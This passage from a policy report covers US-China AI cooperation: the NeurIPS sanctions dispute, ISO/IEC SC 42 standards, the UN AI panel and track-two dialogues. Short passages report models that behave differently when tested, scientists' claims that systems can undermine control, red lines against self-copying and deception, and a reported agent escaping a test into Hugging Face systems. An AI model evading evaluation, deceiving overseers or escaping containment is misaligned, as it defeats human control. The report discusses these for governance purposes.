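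The lawyers' caution was therefore easier to justify than the first NeurIPS rule, but the project handled the removals badly. Maintainers, some of whom had worked unpaid for years, learned of their removal from a public change to a file, without hearing which sanctions applied or what they could do about it.

AI safety researchers build many of their tools the same way, including software that tests models for dangerous abilities. The Entity List rules allow Chinese engineers to help maintain such tools. If Washington moved a Chinese laboratory to the SDN list, its researchers might still be able to publish in an American journal, but they would probably lose any role in maintaining an American-run project, which is a good way to exchange tacit knowledge.

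### Why organisers refuse more than they must

Conference organisers have the same reason as university lawyers to be overcautious. A sanctions violation can cost an American organisation more than $370,000 in civil penalties, even if it was an honest mistake.

Most over-compliance happens in private, but NeurIPS put its excess caution in writing, where thousands of people could read it and complain. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who worked on NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". A professor at a public American university was careful about contact with Chinese colleagues for fear of scrutiny, even though all of the professor's research is in the public domain. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," the professor said.

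However, WIRED had earlier found that American and Chinese researchers largely kept writing NeurIPS papers together despite the tension between their governments. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that collaboration between the two countries in AI peaked in 2019. Both findings can be true if researchers keep working with established partners while fewer new pairs form, as happened to Chinese researchers with American co-authors after 2018.

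Moving NeurIPS out of American jurisdiction, as its critics suggested, would solve less than they hope. Roudi would be happy with the move, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called it the "natural solution". But American sanctions law applies to Americans abroad, so the many American organisers and reviewers would still have to obey it. A Swiss or Singaporean foundation would also have to consider its own government's sanctions. Meeting abroad does help people who can't get an American visa, but NeurIPS can do that without moving its legal home.

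Changing the foundation's board might be more useful. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, none of the board's publicly listed members in 2025 worked at a mainland Chinese institution. If a member from such an institution had seen the draft handbook, they would probably have asked why Huawei was suddenly ineligible.

There is also a case for the stricter rule. Someone who thinks American scientists shouldn't help Huawei or SMIC at all will see peer review as free expert advice, and a conference as a good place for a sanctioned company to recruit. Reuters notes that Huawei had sponsored NeurIPS, and KrASIA reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top-level sponsor in 2025 and had a recruiting stand in San Diego. But shutting out authors protects little technology, because anyone can read the published papers, and it stops American researchers from questioning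 them in person. If the government wants to forbid such contact, it can change the rules openly rather than have a conference's lawyers do it by accident.

### The boycott after the apology

CAST kept its sanctions on NeurIPS after the apology. Under CAST's *Statement* (2026), the conference's papers "will no longer be recognized as representative achievements" in applications for projects that CAST funds. CAST's NeurIPS travel funding would go to Chinese conferences or to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. However, CAST would still recognise a paper's academic influence if a Chinese national society had evaluated the paper fairly.

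Formally, the measure is mild, because CAST controls only its own grants and can't forbid anyone to submit. Its influence comes from what researchers think it signals about the government's wishes. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit because they feared others would think it "politically incorrect" and their careers would suffer. Another, at a Chinese university, was still undecided in April because his co-authors were in different regions and companies and faced different pressures. During the China Initiative, many American scientists similarly dropped projects that no rule prohibited.

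It isn't yet clear how many Chinese researchers stayed away, because there appears to be no public count of Chinese submissions to NeurIPS 2026 or of registrations for Sydney. The few visible signs suggest the boycott was far from complete. The organising committee still lists people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to give the first invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) calls Liu the first serving member of a mainland university or institute to give such a talk at the main conference. But the participation of a few prominent people is weak evidence of what thousands of doctoral students did in May, when papers were due.

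IJCAI, a long-running international AI conference, offers a rough comparison. The China Computer Federation recently downgraded it from its top category to the second. Chinese authors still sent more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting in Germany, over 60% of the total, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. The article concludes that the federation's ratings may matter less than people think. That is plausible, but the article gives no figure for the previous year. Authors can also ignore a lower rating without looking disloyal, which is harder to do with a public call for a boycott in the name of national dignity.

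Visa refusals, which did not involve sanctions, seem to have been the larger obstacle to attending IJCAI. China had the most registrants of any country, at 669, but 雷峰网's reporter saw far fewer in the hall. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, blamed the absences largely on strict officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who had refused many applications.

Some Chinese scientists want to go beyond a boycott. Wang argues that China should build its own system of conferences and journals, partly because AI models learn from scientific papers. He compares Chinese researchers to farmers who plant their best grain in other people's fields and then pay to buy it back. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". The Wire China reports that in the weeks after the dispute, CAST and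 other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how to make the conferences more competitive.

China has every right to strong conferences of its own, and foreigners could attend them. The risk for safety research is that the two countries end up with separate conference systems whose researchers rarely meet. A finding that a common safeguard fails would still reach the other country if the researchers posted their paper online in English. But reviewers from that country would not have checked it, and engineers from rival laboratories would miss the chance to question the researchers in person at a poster session. American law protects the publication of such a paper fairly well, but it can't make a Chinese researcher feel safe submitting one, and Beijing could discourage future submissions without passing a law.

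## Standards committees and the UN scientific panel on AI

The NeurIPS organisers could exclude Chinese laboratories with a few sentences in a handbook. Excluding a country from an international technical standards body is harder, because countries are voting members and no single country controls the body. The United States, China and Russia all still belong to the main ones. Since 2026, people from all three countries have also sat on a UN panel that assesses the science of AI.

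### How countries agree on a standard

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to do something, such as cutting a screw thread or auditing a company. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish many of the most widely used standards. Their members are national standards organisations. ISO's American member, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit, while its Chinese and Russian members are state agencies.

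ISO and the IEC share a committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually called SC 42. It makes a standard in roughly five steps.

1. A member proposes a project, with an outline and a suggested editor. The voting members have twelve weeks to decide whether to start it. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least five must promise to send experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft. They come from companies, universities and government agencies.
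3. The committee's members comment on the draft, and the editor and working group revise it until there is general agreement.
4. All ISO members can vote on the revised draft over three months. Under ISO's rules it passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. The members vote once more if the text has changed in substance, and then ISO and IEC publish it.

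SC 42 has 49 voting members. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are against it, so 13 votes against would stop one if all 49 members voted and nobody else did. The United States and China each have one vote, the same as Malta, so neither can force a standard through or block one without many allies.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages the risks of AI that it builds or uses. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation, such as a hospital that uses AI to sort X-rays, meets them.

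1. Decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, for example how many serious findings the system may miss.
2. Work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and compare the result with that level.
3. Choose measures to reduce the risks, check them against a list of 38 controls in the standard, and give reasons for any it leaves out.
4. Assess what the system could do to patients and to society.
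5. Audit all this, have senior managers review it, and repeat the assessment at planned intervals or after a major change.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives advice on the fourth step, including when in a system's life to assess its impact and how to document the result.

The hospital itself sets the acceptable number of missed findings. Another hospital could tolerate ten times as many and hold the same certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is therefore useful evidence that an organisation has a sensible process, but it is little help in judging whether a particular model is safe. The standard includes no test of whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

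ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, is closer to what AI safety researchers worry about. It deals with the controllability of automated AI systems, which covers how people can observe a system's state, how they take control from it, and what happens if something unexpected occurs during the handover. Xiaoqi Cao, a Chinese engineer, led the work as project editor in a committee with an American chair, while the two countries' governments were restricting each other's technology.

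### The United States, China and Russia in SC 42

Russia hosted the meeting that set up ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in Vladivostok in 2017, and China hosted the committee's first meeting the following April. All three countries are among the 22 voting members on its early membership list. By September 2025 the committee had 49 voting members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

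The United States has the strongest formal position in SC 42. ANSI runs the secretariat, and Wael William Diab, an American, has chaired the committee from the start and will stay until the end of 2027. An American also leads the working group on data. Of the other four main working groups, China leads the one on computational methods, Ireland leads two, and Japan leads one.

Drafting work is spread across several countries. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reappointed editors for 27 projects at a meeting in Versailles, according to its *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Germany, Britain and Japan each had editors on four projects, South Korea on three, and the United States and China on two each.

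At the same meeting the United States and Britain objected to a proposed standard for describing machine learning models, which had a Chinese editor. The Americans also objected to all three proposals with Indian editors, and the British to one with a Korean editor, so their reason may have been that the committee was taking on too much, not rivalry with China. The objections didn't stop any proposal from going to a ballot, and by September 2025 SC 42 counted model descriptions among its new areas of work.

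Russia plays a small part in SC 42. No Russian was among the editors reappointed in Versailles or the officers a year later. The war does not seem to be the cause, since an October 2020 list of editors in the history kept by SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), has no Russians either. Russia was due to host a full meeting in St Petersburg in 2021, but the pandemic moved it online.

Russia still uses the committee's standards. Ершова (2026) reports in *Yuri Hohlov spoke at the IT&MM 2026 plenary session* that a Russian institute translated ISO/IEC 42005 and another SC 42 standard, on the transparency of AI systems. Russia adopted national standards based on both, which have been in force since 1 May 2026. Developers in Moscow and Munich can therefore use much the same advice on assessing harm without being in contact.

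### How standards bodies treated Russia after 2022

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC acted first. Their agreements with Russia's standards agency had let experts attend meetings and committees exchange documents. CEN-CENELEC's *Result of the Vote* (2022) records a unanimous decision on 3 March, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, to suspend cooperation with the Russian and Belarusian agencies. The two bodies also removed those agencies' experts' access to documents and told committees to exclude any Russians who had been attending informally. They suspended work with a regional body of former Soviet states, stopping joint projects on lifts and lighting. Ukraine also belonged to that body, so CEN and CENELEC had to explain that their separate agreement with Ukraine still held.

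ISO and IEC did much less, and neither suspended Russia's membership. On 8 March, ISO's secretary-general told members that ISO had postponed all technical meetings under Russian leadership, with Russia's agreement (Mujica, 2022, *Message from the ISO Secretary-General*). IEC made a similar arrangement.

Members then asked whether they could legally attend meetings with Russians. Mujica (2022) replied two weeks later that ANSI considered this permissible if the process was open and nobody shared proprietary or controlled information. European Commission officials had said informally that ISO meetings counted as multilateral, so EU experts could attend. Germany's standards body, DIN (2022), passed on the same advice while halting its own sales of standards to Russia.

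| Body | Action in 2022 | Russia's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC | Suspended cooperation and removed Russian experts' access | Outside, "until further notice" |
| CEPT, the European conference of postal and telecoms authorities | Suspended Russia and Belarus indefinitely | Outside |
| ISO | Postponed meetings under Russian leadership | Member; runs at least two technical committees |
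| IEC | Agreed with Russia to suspend committee work that it led | Voting member of IEC's scheme for certifying electrical equipment |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Western governments opposed Russian candidates for leading posts | Member, with less influence |

The United States and the EU worked together to keep Russians from leading standards sub-committees at the ITU, a UN agency (Newman, 2022, *US, EU prevent Russians from heading ITU sub-committees on international standards*). In September 2022, the American candidate for secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, beat a Russian by 139 votes to 25, and Russia then lost its seat on the agency's council. Russia's opponents had used elections to take away its influence, but it remained a member.

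ISO's pause on Russian leadership did not last. A Russian delegation attended ISO's General Assembly in Abu Dhabi in September 2022 (Gostinfo, 2022). Russia's committee on conformity assessment, ТК 079, says it voted in the matching ISO committee in 2025. ISO lists a Russian secretariat and chair for its committee on vibration and shock testing machines, and another Russian chair whose term runs to the end of 2029.

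The membership of each body explains most of these differences. European countries control CEN, CENELEC and CEPT, and nearly all of them wanted Russia out. In CEPT, 34 members supported the suspension and one abstained. ISO includes China, India and many other countries that imposed no sanctions, so a vote to suspend Russia could have failed or split the organisation. Its leaders also believed in neutrality, which Mujica defended as a way of "upholding collaboration across borders as a driver for peace".

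Not every Western member agreed. According to Pump Industry, Standards Australia wanted ISO and IEC to condemn the violence and support international pressure on Russia. Chairing a committee brings a country some prestige, so the objection about legitimacy applies here as it does to CERN, but it is weaker for a committee on vibration testing that almost nobody outside the field has heard of.

### The Huawei rule

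American law interfered with standards work more than the war in Ukraine did, though sanctions were not the main difficulty. In 2012 the Treasury told ANSI that work on international standards with embargoed countries was allowed, either under the exemption for publishing or under a general permission for joint work on written publications. ANSI's *OFAC Further Clarifies Its 2012 Guidance on US Participation in ISO* (2016) reports that the Treasury confirmed this for Sudan.

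The export rules were less clear, and they began to cause trouble in May 2019, when the United States added Huawei, one of the most active participants in mobile network standards, to the Entity List. An engineer who explains a design in a standards meeting may be revealing unpublished technology, and the usual exclusion for published information doesn't clearly cover a members-only discussion.

Lawyers at many companies were cautious, so engineers at some American firms stopped engaging with Huawei in standards meetings, and others stayed away from the meetings altogether. Huawei kept attending, and a restriction meant to weaken the company gave it more say over the rules that its American competitors would have to follow. The American firms' trade association and several senators complained about this.

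In June 2020 the Commerce Department let American companies disclose less sensitive technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence, if the purpose was to develop a standard. The rule covered no other listed companies. The department had already listed the Chinese AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, so American companies still needed a licence to disclose the same technology to them, even at a standards meeting that Huawei also attended.

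The department fixed this in September 2022 by extending the permission to cover software and everyone on the Entity List. It revised the rule again in July 2024 to remove more standards work from the controls. ANSI's *New Commerce Rule Supports U.S. Stakeholder Participation in International Standards Setting* (2022) welcomed the 2022 version for allowing American companies to take part in "the full range" of standards work.

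Fixing this unintended problem took over three years. The 2020 rule failed because it named a company, so any new listing could reopen the gap. The 2022 rule protects an activity, regardless of who else takes part. An exemption for AI safety research would last longer if Congress or the Commerce Department also wrote it around the activity, but it would have to define safety research narrowly enough that companies couldn't use it to export other technology.

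### Two assessments of the science

Standards tell organisations what to do. Scientific assessments tell governments what researchers know, and two international ones now cover AI.

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The UN General Assembly created a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by consensus in August 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve three-year terms as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments.

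| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 100 experts for the 2026 edition | 40 members, at most two of any nationality |
| American, Chinese and Russian participation | Americans and Chinese; no known Russians | Two Americans, two Chinese, one Russian |
| Position of the US government | Backed the 2025 edition, declined to back the 2026 one | Voted against appointing the members |
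| Work | Interim report in 2024, full reports in 2025 and 2026, two shorter updates between them | A yearly summary report, the first due for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 |

The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate said that the UN had no business governing AI. China and Russia voted in favour, as did most American allies. Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation.

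The US vote did not remove the two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, because they serve as individuals. The *International AI Safety Report* has similar protection from government pressure. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in, and the report was published even though the United States withheld its support. Governments have more control over climate reports from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, because they must approve each summary line by line.

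This independence has a drawback, because governments can more easily dismiss a text they haven't approved. The American government can ignore both AI assessments, and it has more influence than any other government over the companies that build the most advanced models.

So far the *International AI Safety Report* has produced much more than the UN panel. Its 2026 edition warns that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. It also found that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the most serious risks. Any government can read the report, including Russia's. The UN panel has only 40 members to cover a broader subject, which includes AI's opportunities and effects on society. It will probably examine technical safety in less depth, though Bengio works on both and can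 share findings between them.

The panel's main advantage is that it appears to be the only standing scientific body on AI risk with American, Chinese and Russian members. Its link to Russia is weak, however, because the one Russian member, Neznamov, works on policy, and helping to summarise published research doesn't require contacts in Russian laboratories.

### Speed, coverage and national advantage

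Standards committees and scientific assessments survive political trouble partly because they handle little secret information. The seismologists who agreed on common data formats had the same advantage. A government that pulled its experts out of SC 42 would gain little and lose its vote on documents that its companies may have to follow anyway. The public can read few of SC 42's drafts, and ISO sells most of the finished standards, but any country can join and members have a right to the drafts.

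Slowness is the most obvious drawback. SC 42 set up a group to consider ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2019 and published the standard in December 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. In April 2023 the committee agreed to hold a ballot on a taxonomy of AI methods. At Versailles it moved the taxonomy's publication date to April 2027, and Britain objected to the delay.

Work on the newest systems has barely begun. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that in April 2026 Singapore proposed a standard for testing generative AI, which produces text and images. The standard would cover benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. SC 42 often allows 36 months for a project, and on that schedule the standard would be published in 2029. The working group that China leads has put a "potential AGI related topic" at five years or more away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence,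 is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

Older methods may not transfer to large language models either. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, describes how to prove mathematically that small changes to an input can't change a neural network's answer. Engineers can do this for a small network that recognises road signs, but the calculations are far too big for the largest language models, and it isn't clear what would count as a "small change" to a long conversation.

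Getting dozens of countries to agree takes time, and the delay does less harm to definitions and audit procedures than to tests. The yearly assessments are faster, but they can cover only what companies and researchers have published. Neither SC 42 nor the UN panel sees findings that a laboratory keeps to itself.

The other serious objection is that states use standards to help their own companies. Telecoms provides good evidence of this. In 2019, Huawei and Chinese state bodies proposed a new internet protocol at the ITU. Western governments opposed it because they thought it would make state control easier. Chinese local governments have also paid companies bonuses for leading work on international standards. The United States wants its companies to lead too, and the Commerce Department cited this as a reason for relaxing the Huawei rule.

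The problem is smaller in AI safety because there is less patent income to be made from standards. A mobile network standard may require technology that one company has patented, so every phone maker has to pay that company, whereas a standard that requires a hospital to write down its risks gives nobody a comparable income. A company can still gain if a standard matches its existing practice, and a government could push for weak requirements to save its industry money. The voting rules make it hard for a single company or government to secure such a standard, but they also favour vague wording that nobody objects to strongly enough to vote against.

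SC 42 also builds some personal contact. About 250 people attend its full meetings, half of them online, and some return for years. Wanzhong Ma, the Chinese editor whose project the Americans opposed in 2024, was already editing another in 2020. People who know each other this well could pass on an informal warning, although many are standards specialists who don't work on the most advanced models.

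The committee's most useful new project for rivals may be one on reporting AI incidents. If American and Chinese companies described failures in the same terms, each side could understand the other's reports without a long exchange about terminology. The companies would still need a reason to send the reports and someone on the other side to receive them.

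## Unofficial AI dialogues between Americans and Chinese

A standards committee can discuss only the topics it has agreed to work on. Americans and Chinese who want to discuss other AI risks, such as an AI accident that one country mistakes for an attack, have mostly had to do so in private, unofficial meetings. Their governments held one round of AI talks in May 2024, and the two presidents did not agree to restart them until May 2026. In the meantime, the number of unofficial dialogues grew.

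### Four series

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds up to June 2026, or about two a year, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Scholars, technology experts and former officials met quietly in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). Their agreements are not binding, and two of the American participants, Hass and Edelman, stress in *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over the results.

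In six years of meetings, the two teams have published reports and a joint glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of the same AI terms side by side. They first published the glossary in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Comparing definitions is useful because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", so an American who proposes talks on AI safety and a Chinese official who accepts may have different subjects in mind.

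The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical and much more public. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023, and later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The scientists publish a joint statement after each meeting, and in Beijing and Shanghai they also presented it to senior Chinese officials. According to the series' website, the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, takes no money from companies' AI laboratories. Company staff do take part, however, and the signatories include the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and a researcher from Anthropic.

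The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund. The dialogue covers chips and mobile networks as well as AI. The discussions are off the record, but the two delegations publish their names and a list of joint recommendations. At the eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, the retired admiral Dennis Blair led eight Americans, mostly from business, consulting and research. The 16 Chinese delegates came largely from universities and industry bodies. Neither delegation's list includes anyone from a leading AI laboratory.

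In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), delegates recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres. They also wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a separate dialogue on loss of control, protected from changes in relations between the two governments. The published agreement does not name a source of funding.

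The Asia Society's track 1.5 talks are the least documented of the four. No public list of their participants, funders or results appears to exist. Officials may attend because of that privacy, but it also prevents outsiders from judging what the talks achieve.

### Red lines from Beijing

At the second of the International Dialogues, in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a set of "red lines" for AI. They wanted to prohibit the development of systems that can do any of the following:

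- copy or improve themselves autonomously
- seek power
- deceive their creators
- enable someone to build weapons of mass destruction
- conduct cyberattacks.

The website lists 25 signatories, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and the head of research at ByteDance. The organisers said the officials who heard the proposal the next day were enthusiastic.

Two months later, at an AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on severe AI risks. In language similar to the scientists' red lines, it listed models that deceive people to escape oversight or copy themselves without explicit human approval. The United States signed, but China, where the scientists had met, attended the summit without signing. Neither government seems to have adopted the red lines as policy since. President Xi Jinping came closest in July 2026, when he said at a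 conference in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control, but that principle is too general for any particular model to clearly break it.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits the statements from Oxford and Beijing with informing later official negotiations. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because the same wording could have reached Seoul without the Beijing meeting. In 2023, researchers were already testing whether models could copy themselves, and Bengio was advising governments directly as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*.

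The red lines have also proved hard to keep. At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists declared that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They now asked for "verifiable" red lines, an international body to coordinate verification, and compulsory safety testing before and after release.

### The Brookings essays on non-state actors

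In January 2026, two American and two Chinese participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue published essays on how terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors might misuse AI. Chan made three proposals in *AI risks from non-state actors*.

1. Agree on common guidelines for what AI models should refuse to do in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. Otherwise, a criminal whom an American model turns away can simply try a more permissive Chinese one, or the reverse.
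2. Share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts and what they seemed to want.
3. Set up emergency lines. If a criminal group attacks an American power company and makes the attack look Chinese, Beijing could use the line to deny involvement and help to find the source before Washington retaliates.

The other three authors supported the general idea but saw different difficulties. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings pointed out that computers and biological laboratories are harder to monitor than nuclear sites because they don't have a large, distinctive physical presence. Qi Haotian wanted cooperation to proceed in small steps on specific problems, without holding back developing countries. Zheng Lefeng doubted that two countries would be enough, since criminals can move to wherever the rules are weakest, and wanted to take the subject to the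 UN.

Zheng's doubt applies most to the first proposal. Common guidelines would work fairly well for models that people use through a company's website, but would do much less for models that users can download and alter, which include the best Chinese ones.

The subject of the essays soon appeared in official statements. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the new government talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda, but in July the chair's statement at the Shanghai conference called for cooperation against AI misuse by terrorists and criminal networks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that by September the two governments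 were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. This system closely resembles Chan's third proposal.

The essays probably didn't cause any of this. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in April 2026 by showing unprecedented hacking abilities. Proposals for an AI hotline were also circulating well before January. A more modest and plausible claim is that when the presidents decided to talk about AI, experts from both countries had already identified a subject that neither side found threatening, and officials had little time to find one themselves.

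Good preparation by outsiders doesn't guarantee a good official meeting, though. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings-Tsinghua talks with helping prepare for the governments' Geneva meeting in May 2024. Ryan Hass, who takes part in those talks, calls the meeting "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different ideas of what it was for.

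### Whether more dialogues bring more results

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 track-two dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel. By the spring of 2024 there had been eight since 2022, including track 1.5 dialogues, and only two of those focused on the most advanced systems.

The increase came during the two years when the governments held no AI talks, so more unofficial meetings did not quickly lead to official ones. The unofficial meetings may even have multiplied because the official talks had stopped. The count is also a rough measure of contact, because a series with 14 rounds counts the same as one with two, and some series include no Americans. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, covers four meetings between Chinese and European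 experts.

Extra dialogues are still useful because if a visa refusal or a political quarrel stops one, another may continue, and biologists can discuss subjects that retired admirals can't. But results depend at least as much on whether anyone in government can use the ideas as on the number of dialogues. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in advanced AI, none clearly in charge of testing models or of negotiating with other countries about the models' risks. China has a similar problem. A thirteenth dialogue would do little to help, because its participants would still not know which office to brief.

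Kimmel's survey suggests another obstacle. He asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in track-two work on AI safety, to rate 12 possible subjects for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The track-two group was more optimistic about nearly everything.

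The survey covered only 13 people, all of them Kimmel's contacts or referrals, so it can't show how common these views are. Still, the gap between the two groups makes sense, because former officials remember agreements that failed, such as the 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking, while people in track-two meetings mostly see the other country's most cooperative experts. The former officials may be too pessimistic about a new subject, but they know more about what happens to a good idea once governments start negotiating over it.

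Rivals can sometimes help each other without dialogue. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain it. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, takes this as a sign that international cooperation is important. But the Chinese model was already public, so nobody needed Beijing's permission to use it.

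### What participants can safely discuss

A participant in these meetings could give away something useful to a rival. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, distinguishes two ways this can happen. One is proliferation, when a participant passes on knowledge that helps the other country build more dangerous AI. The other is unintended disclosure, when a participant reveals how advanced their own country's AI is, or where it is weak.

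| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company safeguards | Lessons from having outsiders audit a model | Audit details that expose the model's design or training data |
| Stopping the spread of dangerous AI | When researchers should hold back a publication | How a company protects its model weights |
| How AI could cause a disaster | A published experiment on deceptive models | A fault seen in an unreleased model |
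| Safety methods | Detecting unusual behaviour; keeping AI systems safe when they interact | Better ways to train models on human feedback |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Whether a model could escape human control | Whether a model could help to make a biological weapon |

The last row follows from how testers work. They use special prompts or extra training to bring out a dangerous ability, and anyone who learns the method can do the same. A government might want a model that can design a biological weapon, but it has little use for one that escapes the government's control.

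This distinction was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Guest and Williams's example of escape is a model that copies itself onto a server its developer doesn't control. This usually requires hacking the server, so a good test of escape may also be a test of hacking. Guest and Williams warned that such tests could help people build more capable agents, and that warning now deserves more weight than they gave it.

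Leaks can also be indirect. If an American mentions that a company has begun testing its models for help with biological weapons, Chinese listeners may conclude that the models are close to being able to provide such help. Even if they are wrong, that impression can speed up a race. Chan's second proposal has the same problem, because real examples of misuse show what a country's models can do. Governments would have to decide what to release, since professors at a private meeting can't safely make that choice.

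The obvious drawback of this guidance is that the safest material to discuss is already public. Guest and Williams accept that some discussions would be more productive if participants could describe unpublished findings. A meeting about published work still has some value, because participants can question each other and learn which dangers the other side takes seriously. This matters if each country suspects the other of ignoring a risk. But an engineer who had found a new way for models to evade monitoring could not mention it if they followed the guidance strictly.

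Discussing only published work also reduces the Americans' legal risk. Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are now on the Entity List, and staff from both have signed statements from the International Dialogues. An American who explained an unpublished method to their staff over lunch might need an export licence.

### Doubts about the participants

Critics question whether Chinese participants can speak freely, and the Brookings essays give some reason for concern. Both Chinese authors opposed broad limits on the spread of AI technology, as Beijing does. Neither took up O'Hanlon's closing suggestion that China and Taiwan find a form of coexistence or confederation acceptable to both, although they were replying to Chan rather than to him. But Xiao has politely criticized her own side in public, writing that Beijing has yet to set out a clear agenda for the new government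 talks.

Chinese participants, like the Soviet physicists at Pugwash, have limited freedom to speak. Their conversations with Americans can still be useful, but their reassurances are hard to trust. If a Chinese professor says that no laboratory in the country is training a certain kind of system, the Americans can't tell whether the professor knows this, believes it or has to say it.

The same people keep meeting. Of the 25 signatories in Beijing in March 2024, 18 signed again in Venice six months later. Xiao takes part in the Brookings dialogue and was also in the Chinese delegation to the National Committee's 2025 round. Some of this repetition is desirable because it builds trust. It is more worrying that none of the four people from Chinese companies who signed in Beijing signed in Venice, although Zhipu AI sent its chief scientist instead of its chief executive. A small circle of professors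 can become very comfortable with each other without getting to know the engineers who run the most advanced systems.

Much of the praise for these dialogues comes from people who run or attend them, including Hass, Edelman and Xiao. They know the meetings best, but they would find it hard to conclude that years of their own work had achieved little.

### Different aims, and talk in place of action

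The two sides want different things from these meetings. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. The National Committee's delegates noted that Americans use "AI security" mainly for weapons, cyber operations and loss of control, which doesn't match the Chinese term well. Their recommendations also covered export licences for chips, rare earths and a way for companies to get off American control lists. Chinese participants may agree to discuss loss of control partly to get a hearing on those issues.

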